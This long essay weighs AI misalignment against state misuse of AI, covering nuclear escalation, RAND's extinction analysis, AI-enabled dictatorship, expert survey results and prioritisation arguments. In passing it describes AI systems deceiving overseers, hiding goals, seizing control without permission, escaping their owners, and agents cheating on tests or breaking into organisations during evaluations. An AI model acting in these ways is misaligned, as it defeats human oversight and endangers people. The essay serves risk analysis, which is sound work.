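The essay argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. AI feeds an arms race that leaves every side feeling less secure. It also makes miscalculation easier, because governments can count a rival's ships and warheads but can't measure how good its AI is. AI-generated fakes have already misled leaders of nuclear powers. The first clash between two countries' military AI systems will probably happen in a real crisis, with neither side knowing what to expect.

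The third danger is that leaders would have less time to check a warning and decide how to respond. Some new missiles use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the country under attack detects them later. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes, but with these missiles they would have less than ten.

This last point weakens the essay's reassurance about human control. A president with six minutes to decide may keep the formal authority to launch but still have to rely on a machine's report of the attack. A government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike also has a reason to automate retaliation, as in the cyber version that Dubber and Lazar describe. Keeping a human in charge of the launch is necessary but not enough if that person has no time to question the warning.

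AI Frontiers makes a plausible case that AI raises the risk of nuclear war, but doesn't estimate by how much. Not all of that risk would come from state misuse. If two governments go to war because each misjudges the other's technology, the cause is what Google DeepMind's researchers call a structural risk. State misuse would be one government using AI to blind the other's warning systems or trick its leaders. Counting every AI-related path to nuclear war as state misuse would therefore overstate the risk from misuse.

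### From a million deaths to extinction

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

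RAND researchers concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too many people, spread too widely, and too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The researchers considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could include AI in the chain of decision, AI could deceive the people in charge, or AI could take control without permission. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), their report found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through any of them.

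RAND could not rule out extinction by disease. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could be deadlier, but extinction would still require some way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. RAND also judged that gases with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

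Vermeer says that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding that goal, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

A government almost certainly has no intention of causing human extinction, because its leaders would die with everyone else. RAND set out to test the threat from AI, but its analysis is more reassuring about states than about AI. State misuse is much more likely to kill a million people than to kill everyone. It could still lead to extinction indirectly because, according to the RAND report, a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

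Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control could take centuries to hunt down the survivors. This is a fair criticism of scenarios that depend on one sudden disaster, although it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the hardest part. It also gives little reason to think states are more dangerous, because few governments would want to kill all the survivors, however much time they had.

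### Repression that never ends

A permanent world dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe even if few people died. Dictators have always needed informers and analysts to find opponents, soldiers and police to suppress them, and workers to produce wealth. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, and a regime is in serious trouble when enough of them do.

AI could reduce this dependence in stages. The surveillance systems in Mali and China already use it to do some of the work of analysts. If drones and robots could arrest or kill people reliably, a ruler would need fewer soldiers. And if machines did most of the work in the economy, he could ignore a general strike.

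According to Kreps and colleagues, Fearon cites a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize power. In their scenario, a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project creates an AI workforce that is loyal to one person. Others might find this loyalty hard to detect, and the workforce might control armies of robots and drones. Machines built to obey one person would fire on a crowd even when human soldiers might refuse.

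People could also lose power without a coup. Dubber and Lazar summarise an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues about gradual disempowerment. As AI outperforms people in more and more roles, governments and companies rely on people less and so have less reason to serve their interests. No dictator has to plan this, so it is closer to a structural risk than to misuse, but a ruler could take advantage of it.

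Today's governments are still far from this point because they need human police, and human technicians to keep the machines running. A ruler would also have to be sure that the AI was loyal, and someone would have to inherit its loyalty when he died. Even then, a dictatorship in one country would not be guaranteed to last, since foreign rivals might defeat or outperform it. To remove that possibility, the regime would have to control all or nearly all of the world.

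Martin rates lasting, expanding totalitarianism as having low plausibility but moderate to high severity, and considers war the biggest misuse threat. Totalitarian states are rare, and Martin thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. In one of Martin's scenarios, a government introduces surveillance to stop terrorists from using dangerous AI, then gradually extends it and never gives it up. Martin is less sure about AI tools for persuasion, whose effects are hard to analyse. Martin describes these ratings as first impressions, so they should not carry much weight.

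The low rating applies to a world dictatorship. It would be much easier for a government to use AI to stay in power in one country for fifty years. Such a government might never kill a million people, and its rule would not be an existential catastrophe, but it could ruin the lives of everyone who lived there. Comparing the two risks only by counting deaths would miss most of this harm.

### Can states be deterred?

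States have a lot to lose, which is one reason to worry less about them than about a misaligned AI. A state's enemies can threaten its cities, army and leaders, whereas an AI that had copied itself across the internet might have nothing comparable to protect.

Fearon makes a good case that this restraint will survive much better AI. To attack a nuclear power safely, a state would have to destroy or block almost all of that power's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The nuclear power could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This would also make a world dictatorship harder to establish, but it would protect a repressive nuclear power from anyone who wanted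 to overthrow it by force.

Deterrence does not work equally well against all four dangers.

| Danger | Can the victims retaliate? | Would the harm rebound on the government responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on infrastructure | Yes, if they can identify the attacker and have the means | Possibly, if the weapon spreads |
| Biological attack | Yes, if they can identify the attacker and have the means | Probably, if the disease is contagious |
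| Nuclear war | Yes, if they or their allies have nuclear weapons | Yes, if they retaliate |
| Lasting repression | Hardly, since they are the government's own citizens | No, the government benefits |

Identifying the attacker is often the hardest part. Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that a large missile strike would be obvious, while a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination might stay hidden. A government that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear punishment. It could also give the weapon to a proxy group and deny involvement. Dubber and Lazar warn against this because such groups may lack the discipline to control a cyber agent.

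Fear of falling behind can lead a state to attack a rival it would otherwise only deter. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might strike first because it thinks a rival is about to make its own nuclear weapons useless, even if the rival is nowhere near doing so. Miles Brundage, another contributor, has the same worry. Coming second was tolerable in earlier arms races. AI Frontiers notes that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against the American 3,700. But leaders seem to believe that whoever comes second in AI will lose everything. Some strategists want states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

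Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states can't tell what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. But speed without openness would not help much, and states that fear each other have little reason to reveal their progress.

Deterrence also fails once a government can no longer control its weapon. A threat of retaliation may persuade a government not to release a cyber agent, but it can't stop an agent that is already out of the government's control. If the agent is a dead hand, designed to retaliate automatically, the government has deliberately given up the ability to call it off.

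Finally, retaliation protects only people who can retaliate, or who have allies willing to do it for them. A government that used AI to starve a weak neighbour or massacre a minority at home might kill a million people without facing a serious threat in return.

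## What makes a risk deserve attention, and how experts rank the two

Even if everyone agreed that misalignment was a larger danger than state misuse, an additional researcher or million dollars might do more good on state misuse. It could be that nobody knows how to reduce the danger of misalignment, or that more people already work on it than there are useful projects for them.

### The next unit of effort

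The expected loss from a risk is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of an event that kills 10 million people has an expected loss of one million deaths, and so does a 1% chance of an event that kills 100 million. Most risks could cause harm of many different sizes, so their expected loss is the sum of each possible size multiplied by its probability.

Tractability is how much of that loss a given amount of effort would prevent. Neglectedness is how little other people are already doing about the risk. It matters because people tend to do the easiest and most useful projects first, so later effort achieves less. Marginal value combines these factors into how much harm one more unit of money or work would prevent, given what others are already doing.

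*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that work on misaligned AI is both neglected and tractable. The guide also lists objections. The problem may be extremely difficult, or future systems may be so different that today's work won't help with them, and either would make the work less tractable. Developers might also solve the problem anyway while trying to make their products useful, in which case extra effort would add little.

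"Attention" can mean public interest, skilled researchers' time or government spending, which are hard to exchange for one another. A newspaper can cover both risks in the same week, but a mathematician who studies how models form goals can't easily switch to tracing the suppliers of a surveillance system. The complaint that paperclips distract people from state misuse could therefore be true of news coverage without being true of research.

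### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a foundation has 100 units of effort, where a unit might be one research team for a year. It gives x units to misalignment and the other 100 − x to state misuse. With no effort at all, misalignment has an expected loss of L and state misuse an expected loss of M. The loss that remains after the work is

L e^(−0.01x) + M e^(−0.04(100 − x))

The figures 0.01 and 0.04 stand for tractability. The first unit of work removes about 1% of the loss from misalignment, or about 4% of the loss from state misuse. Each further unit removes the same percentage of the remaining loss, so it prevents less harm than the unit before.

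At the best division, one more unit would prevent the same amount of harm on either risk. If it didn't, the foundation could do better by moving a unit to the risk where it would prevent more. This gives

0.01 L e^(−0.01x) = 0.04 M e^(−0.04(100 − x))

If r is the ratio of the two expected losses, L/M, taking logarithms gives x = (ln r + 4 − ln 4)/0.05, or

x = (ln r + 2.614)/0.05

| Expected loss from misalignment, as a multiple of that from state misuse (r) | Units for misalignment | Units for state misuse |
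|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | 66 | 34 |
| 5 | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 98 | 2 |
| 10.9 or more | 100 | 0 |

When the losses are equal, misalignment gets slightly more than half of the units, even though the first unit does four times as much good on misuse as it would on misalignment. The foundation should put roughly the first 35 units into misuse, which cuts the loss there to a quarter of its original size. After that, a unit does equal good on either risk, but the value of work on misuse falls four times as fast, so the foundation should give misalignment four of every five units.

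The best plan gives all 100 units to work on misalignment only if the expected loss from misalignment is more than about 10.9 times that from state misuse, and gives them all to work on misuse only if the expected loss from misuse is about 14 times that from misalignment. Between those limits the best plan funds both, and the split doesn't have to be exact. With equal expected losses, giving misalignment anywhere from 40 to 60 units leaves less than 3% more harm than the best split. Giving all 100 units to misuse would leave 37% more harm, and giving them all to misalignment would leave 85% more.

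The tractability figures matter as much as the sizes of the risks. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to prevent misalignment might lower its tractability from 0.01 to 0.001. Misalignment's share would then drop from 52 units to 8 if the losses were equal, and from 84 to 47 if misalignment were five times as large a risk as misuse. The budget matters too. If the foundation had only 30 units and the losses were equal, it should spend them all on misuse.

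The formula also assumes that nobody else is working on either risk. Suppose governments and security companies had already put 60 units into state misuse, and nobody had put any into misalignment. If the two losses were equal before that work, the foundation's first unit would do nearly three times as much good on misalignment as on state misuse.

The returns on some work don't follow such a smooth curve. A treaty may achieve nothing until enough countries sign it, and a partial solution to misalignment may be no better than none. Splitting the money can then waste all of it. The example also treats the two risks as separate, although some work reduces both.

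A simpler rule is to divide effort in proportion to expected harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that recommends this. In the example, the rule comes close to the best allocation: misalignment gets 50 units when the best figure is 52, and 83 when the best figure is 84. But this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. If misalignment's tractability were 0.001, the rule would still give it 83 units, while the best figure would be 47.

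### What 272 experts said

In the same paper, Saeri and colleagues report a survey that is the largest attempt to compare the two risks on one scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

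Each expert assessed only the risks they said they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that nobody would take extra measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

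| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no extra measures | With pragmatic measures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | AI with abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Deliberate use of AI by anyone to build or use weapons |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands |
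| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | Misalignment |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Developers or states race and release unsafe systems |

Saeri and colleagues say that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals by 8 percentage points, to 9%. This implies a chance of about 17% without those measures, give or take a point for rounding.

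The five risks that the study presents as the most severe are those with the highest average severity, and misalignment is not among them. But misalignment has a much higher chance of causing catastrophe than false information, which is fifth on the list with a 12.8% chance, and about the same chance as competitive dynamics, which is also in the top five.

The survey puts deliberate use of weapons and cyberattacks about four percentage points ahead of misalignment. The gap is small, and the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) includes the 17% for misalignment. The two figures also come from different, though probably overlapping, groups, since 84 experts claimed to know about weapons and cyberattacks and 125 about AI pursuing its own goals.

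One question, open to all the experts, asked them to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). Misalignment didn't make the top five here either. This is better evidence that experts worry more about misuse in the near term, but they chose from a long list, and no risk was chosen by even a third of them.

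### Overlapping headings

State misuse falls under several of the 24 risks rather than having its own category. The closest category, weapons and cyberattacks, includes criminals and lone attackers as well as national weapons programmes. Government use of AI to track dissidents belongs under disinformation, surveillance and influence, while using it to entrench a government's rule could fall under power centralisation. One expert even raised AI that discriminates against Uyghurs as an example of unfair discrimination. A figure for state misuse would have to combine a part of each category, and the study gives no way to tell how large those parts should be.

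Misalignment is easier to find on the list, but it appears in more than one category. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from misaligned systems, and the definition of AI pursuing its own goals includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power. An AI that hacked its way out of a laboratory and then attacked a power grid would fit both. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore should not be counted wholly towards either misalignment or misuse, or added to another figure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, and say that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

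### A scale that suits misuse

The $100 billion threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. An attack about seven times as costly as WannaCry and NotPetya combined would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. Misuse is therefore already close to the financial threshold at the start of the five years, and criminals have a long record of it.

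The rest of the scale has a similar effect. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, says experts had to use the highest level that any one type of harm reached. The top level for privacy is a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". An expert could reasonably read this as including a single country, which would make state misuse much more likely to qualify. Human extinction falls into the same category as a $100 billion loss, so misalignment does not score higher for having a worse worst case. Saeri and colleagues concede that the same level may not be equally severe across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

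The five-year horizon also helps misuse rank higher, because states already misuse AI, while the worst forms of misalignment need systems that don't exist yet. In his argument for catastrophe, Joe Carlsmith allowed until 2070 for powerful agents to appear. Saeri and colleagues chose five years so that experts could rely on trends they could observe, and thought that 10 to 15 years would add much more uncertainty. This was sensible for a survey, but the results don't show how the same experts would rank the two risks over the rest of the century. Someone who agrees with Jacob Coxon that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 would not object to the five-year horizon.

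The figure of 17% is an average of very different opinions about misalignment. In written comments, one expert said that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals, while others expected substantial or severe harm and doubted that the proposed measures would do much. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation.

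### Can the percentages be taken literally?

The experts' estimates are probably too high for at least some of the risks. Even with pragmatic measures in place, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, meaning a million deaths or comparable damage. The list includes toxic content and systems that work less well for some groups of people, and it is hard to believe that either is that likely to do so much harm within five years. The question format may explain some of this, because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each.

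Saeri and colleagues mention other reasons for caution. Their experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and all of them rated their own field. The survey also took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covered the results the week after news of that attack and linked them to it, so many readers may have thought the experts were responding to those events.

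If these biases raise all the figures by a similar amount, the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. By this standard, both misalignment and misuse need work now, whichever is larger. This argument depends on the percentages being about right, however, and Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparison, not an objective threshold.

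The survey's biggest limitation for setting priorities is that nobody asked the experts how tractable each risk was. The gap between the two scenarios is some indirect evidence. The experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 percentage points from 21%, and from misalignment by 8 points from about 17%. Both reductions are a little under half, whereas the worked example assumed that work on misuse was four times as effective at the start. But each expert imagined their own set of measures, and nobody estimated the cost. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the larger reductions may only reflect higher starting risks.

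### Estimates of extinction

The Delphi study didn't ask how likely each risk was to kill everyone. Saeri and colleagues instead cite a forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. The tournament's report gives that figure as the median for specialists. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38%.

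Evan Hubinger's estimate, more than 10% within a decade, is much higher. If the danger were the same every year, the tournament's 3% would come to about 0.04% a year and Hubinger's 10% to about 1%, roughly 27 times as high. The danger would presumably rise as AI improved, so these annual figures only put both estimates on one scale. The tournament took place in 2022, before the recent progress in AI agents, so its figures may be out of date. Hubinger has seen that progress from the inside, but his estimate is one person's opinion, and he has no published record of such forecasts to check it against.

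The estimated chance of a catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold for counting one. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, where one tournament's threshold was 800 million deaths. The 21% their own experts gave for weapons and cyberattacks is at least 60 times as high. The two results are compatible because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than 800 million deaths, but a quoted "chance of an AI catastrophe" means little without its threshold.

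Neither extinction estimate comes with a matching one for state misuse. Hubinger's presumably refers to misaligned AI, while the tournament's covers extinction from AI by any cause. Misuse ranks slightly higher at the Delphi study's threshold, but misalignment probably ranks higher for extinction, which no government has much reason to want. The extinction ranking is an inference from separate sources, because no group of experts has assessed both risks on both measures.

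Extinction also dominates any calculation of expected loss that includes it. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. To match that, state misuse would need something like a 20% chance of killing 40 million. People disagree about whether such a small and uncertain probability should carry so much weight.

### What institutions have chosen

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. All of the government's main examples were forms of misuse, but it did not mention misuse by British agencies.

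But AISI kept working on misalignment after its change of name, which reflects how ministers wanted to present the institute more than how it divides its effort. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, with money from other governments, companies and charities. Its tests in 2026 also produced some of the best evidence of agents that go beyond their task.

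The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (there is also a 2026 edition), issued by an international group of researchers, does not rank the two risks. It divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Testing whether a model can break into a network counts as risk assessment, whether the worry is a rogue agent or a hostile government. Google DeepMind's safety plan likewise covers both misuse and misalignment.

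Spending on each risk is hard to measure. Funders of alignment research usually label it as such. Cyber defence agencies, counter-intelligence services, export-control offices and human rights groups all do some of the work against state misuse, and most of them would exist without AI. Counting projects with "AI" in the title would therefore make state misuse look more neglected than it is.

Companies that build AI have a commercial reason to fund work on misalignment, because they want products that follow instructions. However, Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost itself, while the benefits go to everyone. Companies may therefore fix the faults that annoy customers and do too little about those that would harm the rest of the world.

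The experts in the Delphi study gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That works reasonably well for misalignment and for attacks by foreign states, which governments have good reason to resist. It fails when a government itself misuses AI. Mali's intelligence service, for example, will not pay for research on restraining its own surveillance platform. Within state misuse, repression at home is therefore probably more neglected than foreign hacking, and money from outside government is likely to achieve more there.

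## The arguments for putting one risk first

An argument for putting one risk first has to show that the risk is real and explain why the other should get lower priority. Several well-known arguments on both sides leave out the second part.

### Recorded cases and known adversaries

The simplest argument for putting state misuse first is that governments have already harmed people with AI, while nobody has caught a misaligned AI trying to take over the world. Investigators often have a fair idea of who was responsible for the harm governments have done. On this argument, scarce effort should go first to harms that people have seen.

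Two essays written after the attack on Hugging Face take roughly this view, though both worry about misuse by anyone, not only by states. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, thinks people are much more likely to use AI to kill and harm one another than to be killed by AI itself. An essay in Breakthrough Journal calls the paperclip maximiser farcical and finds "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment" in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. According to the essay, every high-profile incident happened while a developer was training a model or testing its limits.

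That standard leaves out developers' internal use of AI, where a serious failure would probably start. Developers run their most capable models internally before they sell them, sometimes with fewer restrictions. The agents also broke into real organisations, even though the exercise was a test, so misalignment has recorded cases too. Neither misalignment nor state misuse has a recorded catastrophe. A history of surveillance and stolen emails is good evidence that governments will keep spying, but it is weak evidence of whether one of them will release a disease, just as a history of agents cheating on tests is weak evidence of whether an AI will seize power.

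Michael Hiltzik gives a deadlier example in his Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He writes that at the start of the Iran war American forces bombed a primary school, killing as many as 180 people, most of them girls, after relying on AI to identify the school as a target. But if the military mistook the school for something else, it did not use AI to attack children on purpose. The AI's part would then be a mistake in Google DeepMind's terms, and more reliable AI would be part of the remedy. The case shows how much harm a state can do with AI, but not that deliberate misuse will be the main cause of such harm.

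Hiltzik's broader point is that we should worry about people, because everything AI does goes back to something people did. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. As they present it, AI threatens humanity only because people are careless, foolish or malicious. We have good reason to correct those failings anyway, so we needn't spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. They reply that if every harm counts as a human failing when traced back far enough, the claim is true but uninformative. We have to study the takeover scenarios to know which failings matter.

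The argument from evidence does support funding investigators and acting on what they find. A government can sanction a contractor or prosecute a hacker only when it knows who they are, and state misuse involves people it can identify. But the argument doesn't show that state misuse is more likely than a paperclip maximiser to end in catastrophe.

### Which danger comes first

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a LessWrong post from before the release of GPT-4, argues that deliberate harm deserves priority because it will come earlier. (The high-order bit of a binary number is the digit that counts most.) According to the post, AI improves step by step, so systems that can help people do great harm will exist before any that can take over, and some people will use them for harm. The post concludes that surviving this period should come first, because humanity can face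 a misaligned superintelligence only if it lasts that long.

The claim about timing has good support. Dubber and Lazar think the world will almost certainly have to deal with autonomous military cyber agents long before superintelligent ones.

The argument's claim about survival is weak. As one reader commented under the post, earlier misuse can stop humanity from reaching the later danger only if the misuse is itself an existential catastrophe. Surveillance and hacking would not be, and even a war that killed millions would leave people able to build a superintelligence, perhaps more hastily. The post's author replied that somebody could tell each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, and that this would succeed somewhat earlier than an accident would. A commenter answered that the two disasters would come so close together that preventing the deliberate one would delay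 the end of humanity very little. This is a serious problem for the argument, because AI that could be misused to end humanity would have to be nearly strong enough to take over by itself, so misuse of weaker AI much earlier probably couldn't end humanity.

The post's figures don't show that misuse is the larger danger either. It starts from an estimate by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, that if people develop AGI by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential through loss of control of AGI. The post says this estimate makes sense only for futures where humanity has already survived deliberate harm. In a comment, the author puts the chance without that condition at "well below 5%".

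Let m be the chance that deliberate misuse ruins humanity's prospects first. The chance that misalignment does so is then 0.15 × (1 − m). Misuse is the larger risk only if m is above about 13%, and the post gives no estimate of m. If m were 5%, the chance for misalignment would be 14.25%, nearly three times as high. A higher m alone would reduce the misalignment risk to 5% only if m reached about 67%.

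The author makes no such claim. The "well below 5%" figure also allows for futures in which work on deliberate harm makes alignment easier or a worldwide moratorium stops AI research in time. These possibilities may be good reasons to fear misalignment less, but humanity survives in those futures, so they can't also show that misuse will destroy it.

### Surviving both

Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, misuse has a 20% chance, and neither affects the other. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Halving the risk from misalignment raises this to 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. Halving the risk from misuse raises it to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so on these figures misuse should come first.

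The order of events doesn't affect the result, because 0.9 × 0.8 is the same as 0.8 × 0.9. If misuse still came first but had the 10% chance, and misalignment had the 20% chance, then halving misalignment would be the better choice, by 81% to 76%. Halving misuse is better in the original example because misuse is the larger risk.

The comparison also depends on both risks costing the same to halve. Halving misuse adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival and halving misalignment adds four, so misuse is the better investment only if halving it costs less than 2.25 times as much as halving misalignment. Suppose the money that would halve misalignment could cut misuse only from 20% to 16%. Spending it on misuse would then give a 75.6% chance of survival, and spending it on misalignment would give 76%, making misalignment the better investment. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either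 cost. Halving state misuse might require changing how armed governments behave, while halving misalignment might require a discovery that researchers have not yet made.

The other assumption is that the two disasters are independent, meaning that knowing whether one would happen doesn't change the probability of the other. The table keeps the 10% and 20% but changes how the two disasters are related.

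| How the disasters are related | Survival now | Misalignment halved | Misuse halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72% | 76% | 81% |
| They never threaten the same future | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Misalignment threatens only futures that misuse would ruin anyway | 80% | 80% | 85% |

In the last row, misuse would ruin 20 of every 100 possible futures, and misalignment would ruin 10 of those 20. Halving misalignment saves none of these futures, because misuse ruins them anyway. Halving misuse spares 10 futures from misuse, but misalignment still ruins five of them if the benefit is spread evenly across the 20.

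Misuse stays ahead in all three rows, but its lead can nearly disappear if the two risks share a cause. Dubber and Lazar's cyber agent is a state weapon that escapes from its owner, so research on keeping AI under control might prevent that disaster as well as ordinary misalignment. If escaped weapons make up half of the 20%, and the research that halves misalignment also halves the escapes, misuse falls to 15%. Survival then rises to 0.95 × 0.85, or 80.75%, about the same as the 81% from halving misuse directly.

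A different connection would favour work on misuse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even if those harms could never destroy humanity by themselves. If hostile uses of AI push frightened governments into deploying systems they haven't tested, then preventing misuse also prevents some misalignment, and the 81% is too low. Without knowing which of these connections is stronger, nobody can use the multiplication to decide which risk to put first.

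### Knowing what to do

Dubber and Lazar offer a more practical reason to look at what states are doing. They say the usual accounts of loss of control, including Bostrom's, show that a catastrophe is conceivable but give no "action-relevant guidance". Such accounts multiply conditional probabilities without explaining how a misaligned system would cause large-scale damage. A reader could reasonably conclude that, unless AI leaps ahead without warning, people can wait for clearer signs before acting.

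Those who put state misuse first offer a far more specific scenario than the paperclip maximiser. A government tells an AI agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent gets into the electoral commission's network and learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter rolls a week before polling day. It wipes the servers and the backups the day before printing. A commission that reads this can see that it needs an offline copy of the rolls and a way to separate its networks. Supporters of this view argue that if effort should go where people know how to use it, it should go to dangers of this kind.

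The catastrophe Dubber and Lazar fear is a loss of control. They criticise AI safety researchers for overlooking a plausible route to the outcome that worries those researchers most. Their argument therefore favours concrete scenarios over vague ones, but it can't by itself favour misuse over misalignment.

The complaint is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2025, because the incidents of 2026 gave developers specific faults to correct, such as training that rewards undetected cheating. It remains fair about superintelligence, because nobody can yet describe the system that needs fixing.

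People can have a clear account of misuse and still not know what to do about it. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on cyber agents would work, because disclosing the software flaws a state relies on makes them useless, and because code can leak. Anthropic describes the Malian surveillance platform in great detail, but the description gives outsiders no way to switch the platform off.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

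Critics were complaining before the current alarm that stories like the paperclip maximiser draw attention away from real harm. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, and David Thorstad made it on his blog in 2024. Many critics repeated it after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) says AI companies have distracted people from nuclear war, terrorism, fascism and pandemics. Breakthrough Journal comes closest to a claim about misuse, saying that fear of misaligned superintelligence has diverted time and attention from the ways people might misuse AI. AI Frontiers likewise calls for attention to the pressures that could lead people into a nuclear war, rather than to the trope of a machine that launches one.

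Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today. The first premise is that such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from present harm.

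Swoboda and colleagues find both premises of the distraction argument largely unsupported. For instance, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and more investment need not take anything away from work on present harms. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what one would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Their logic is sound, but it does not rule out some distraction, and their evidence is a handful of examples that end in 2024. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.

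*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim directly. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others read five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or nothing. Everyone then rated the various dangers.

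People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They were generally no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried every group more than extinction did. In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

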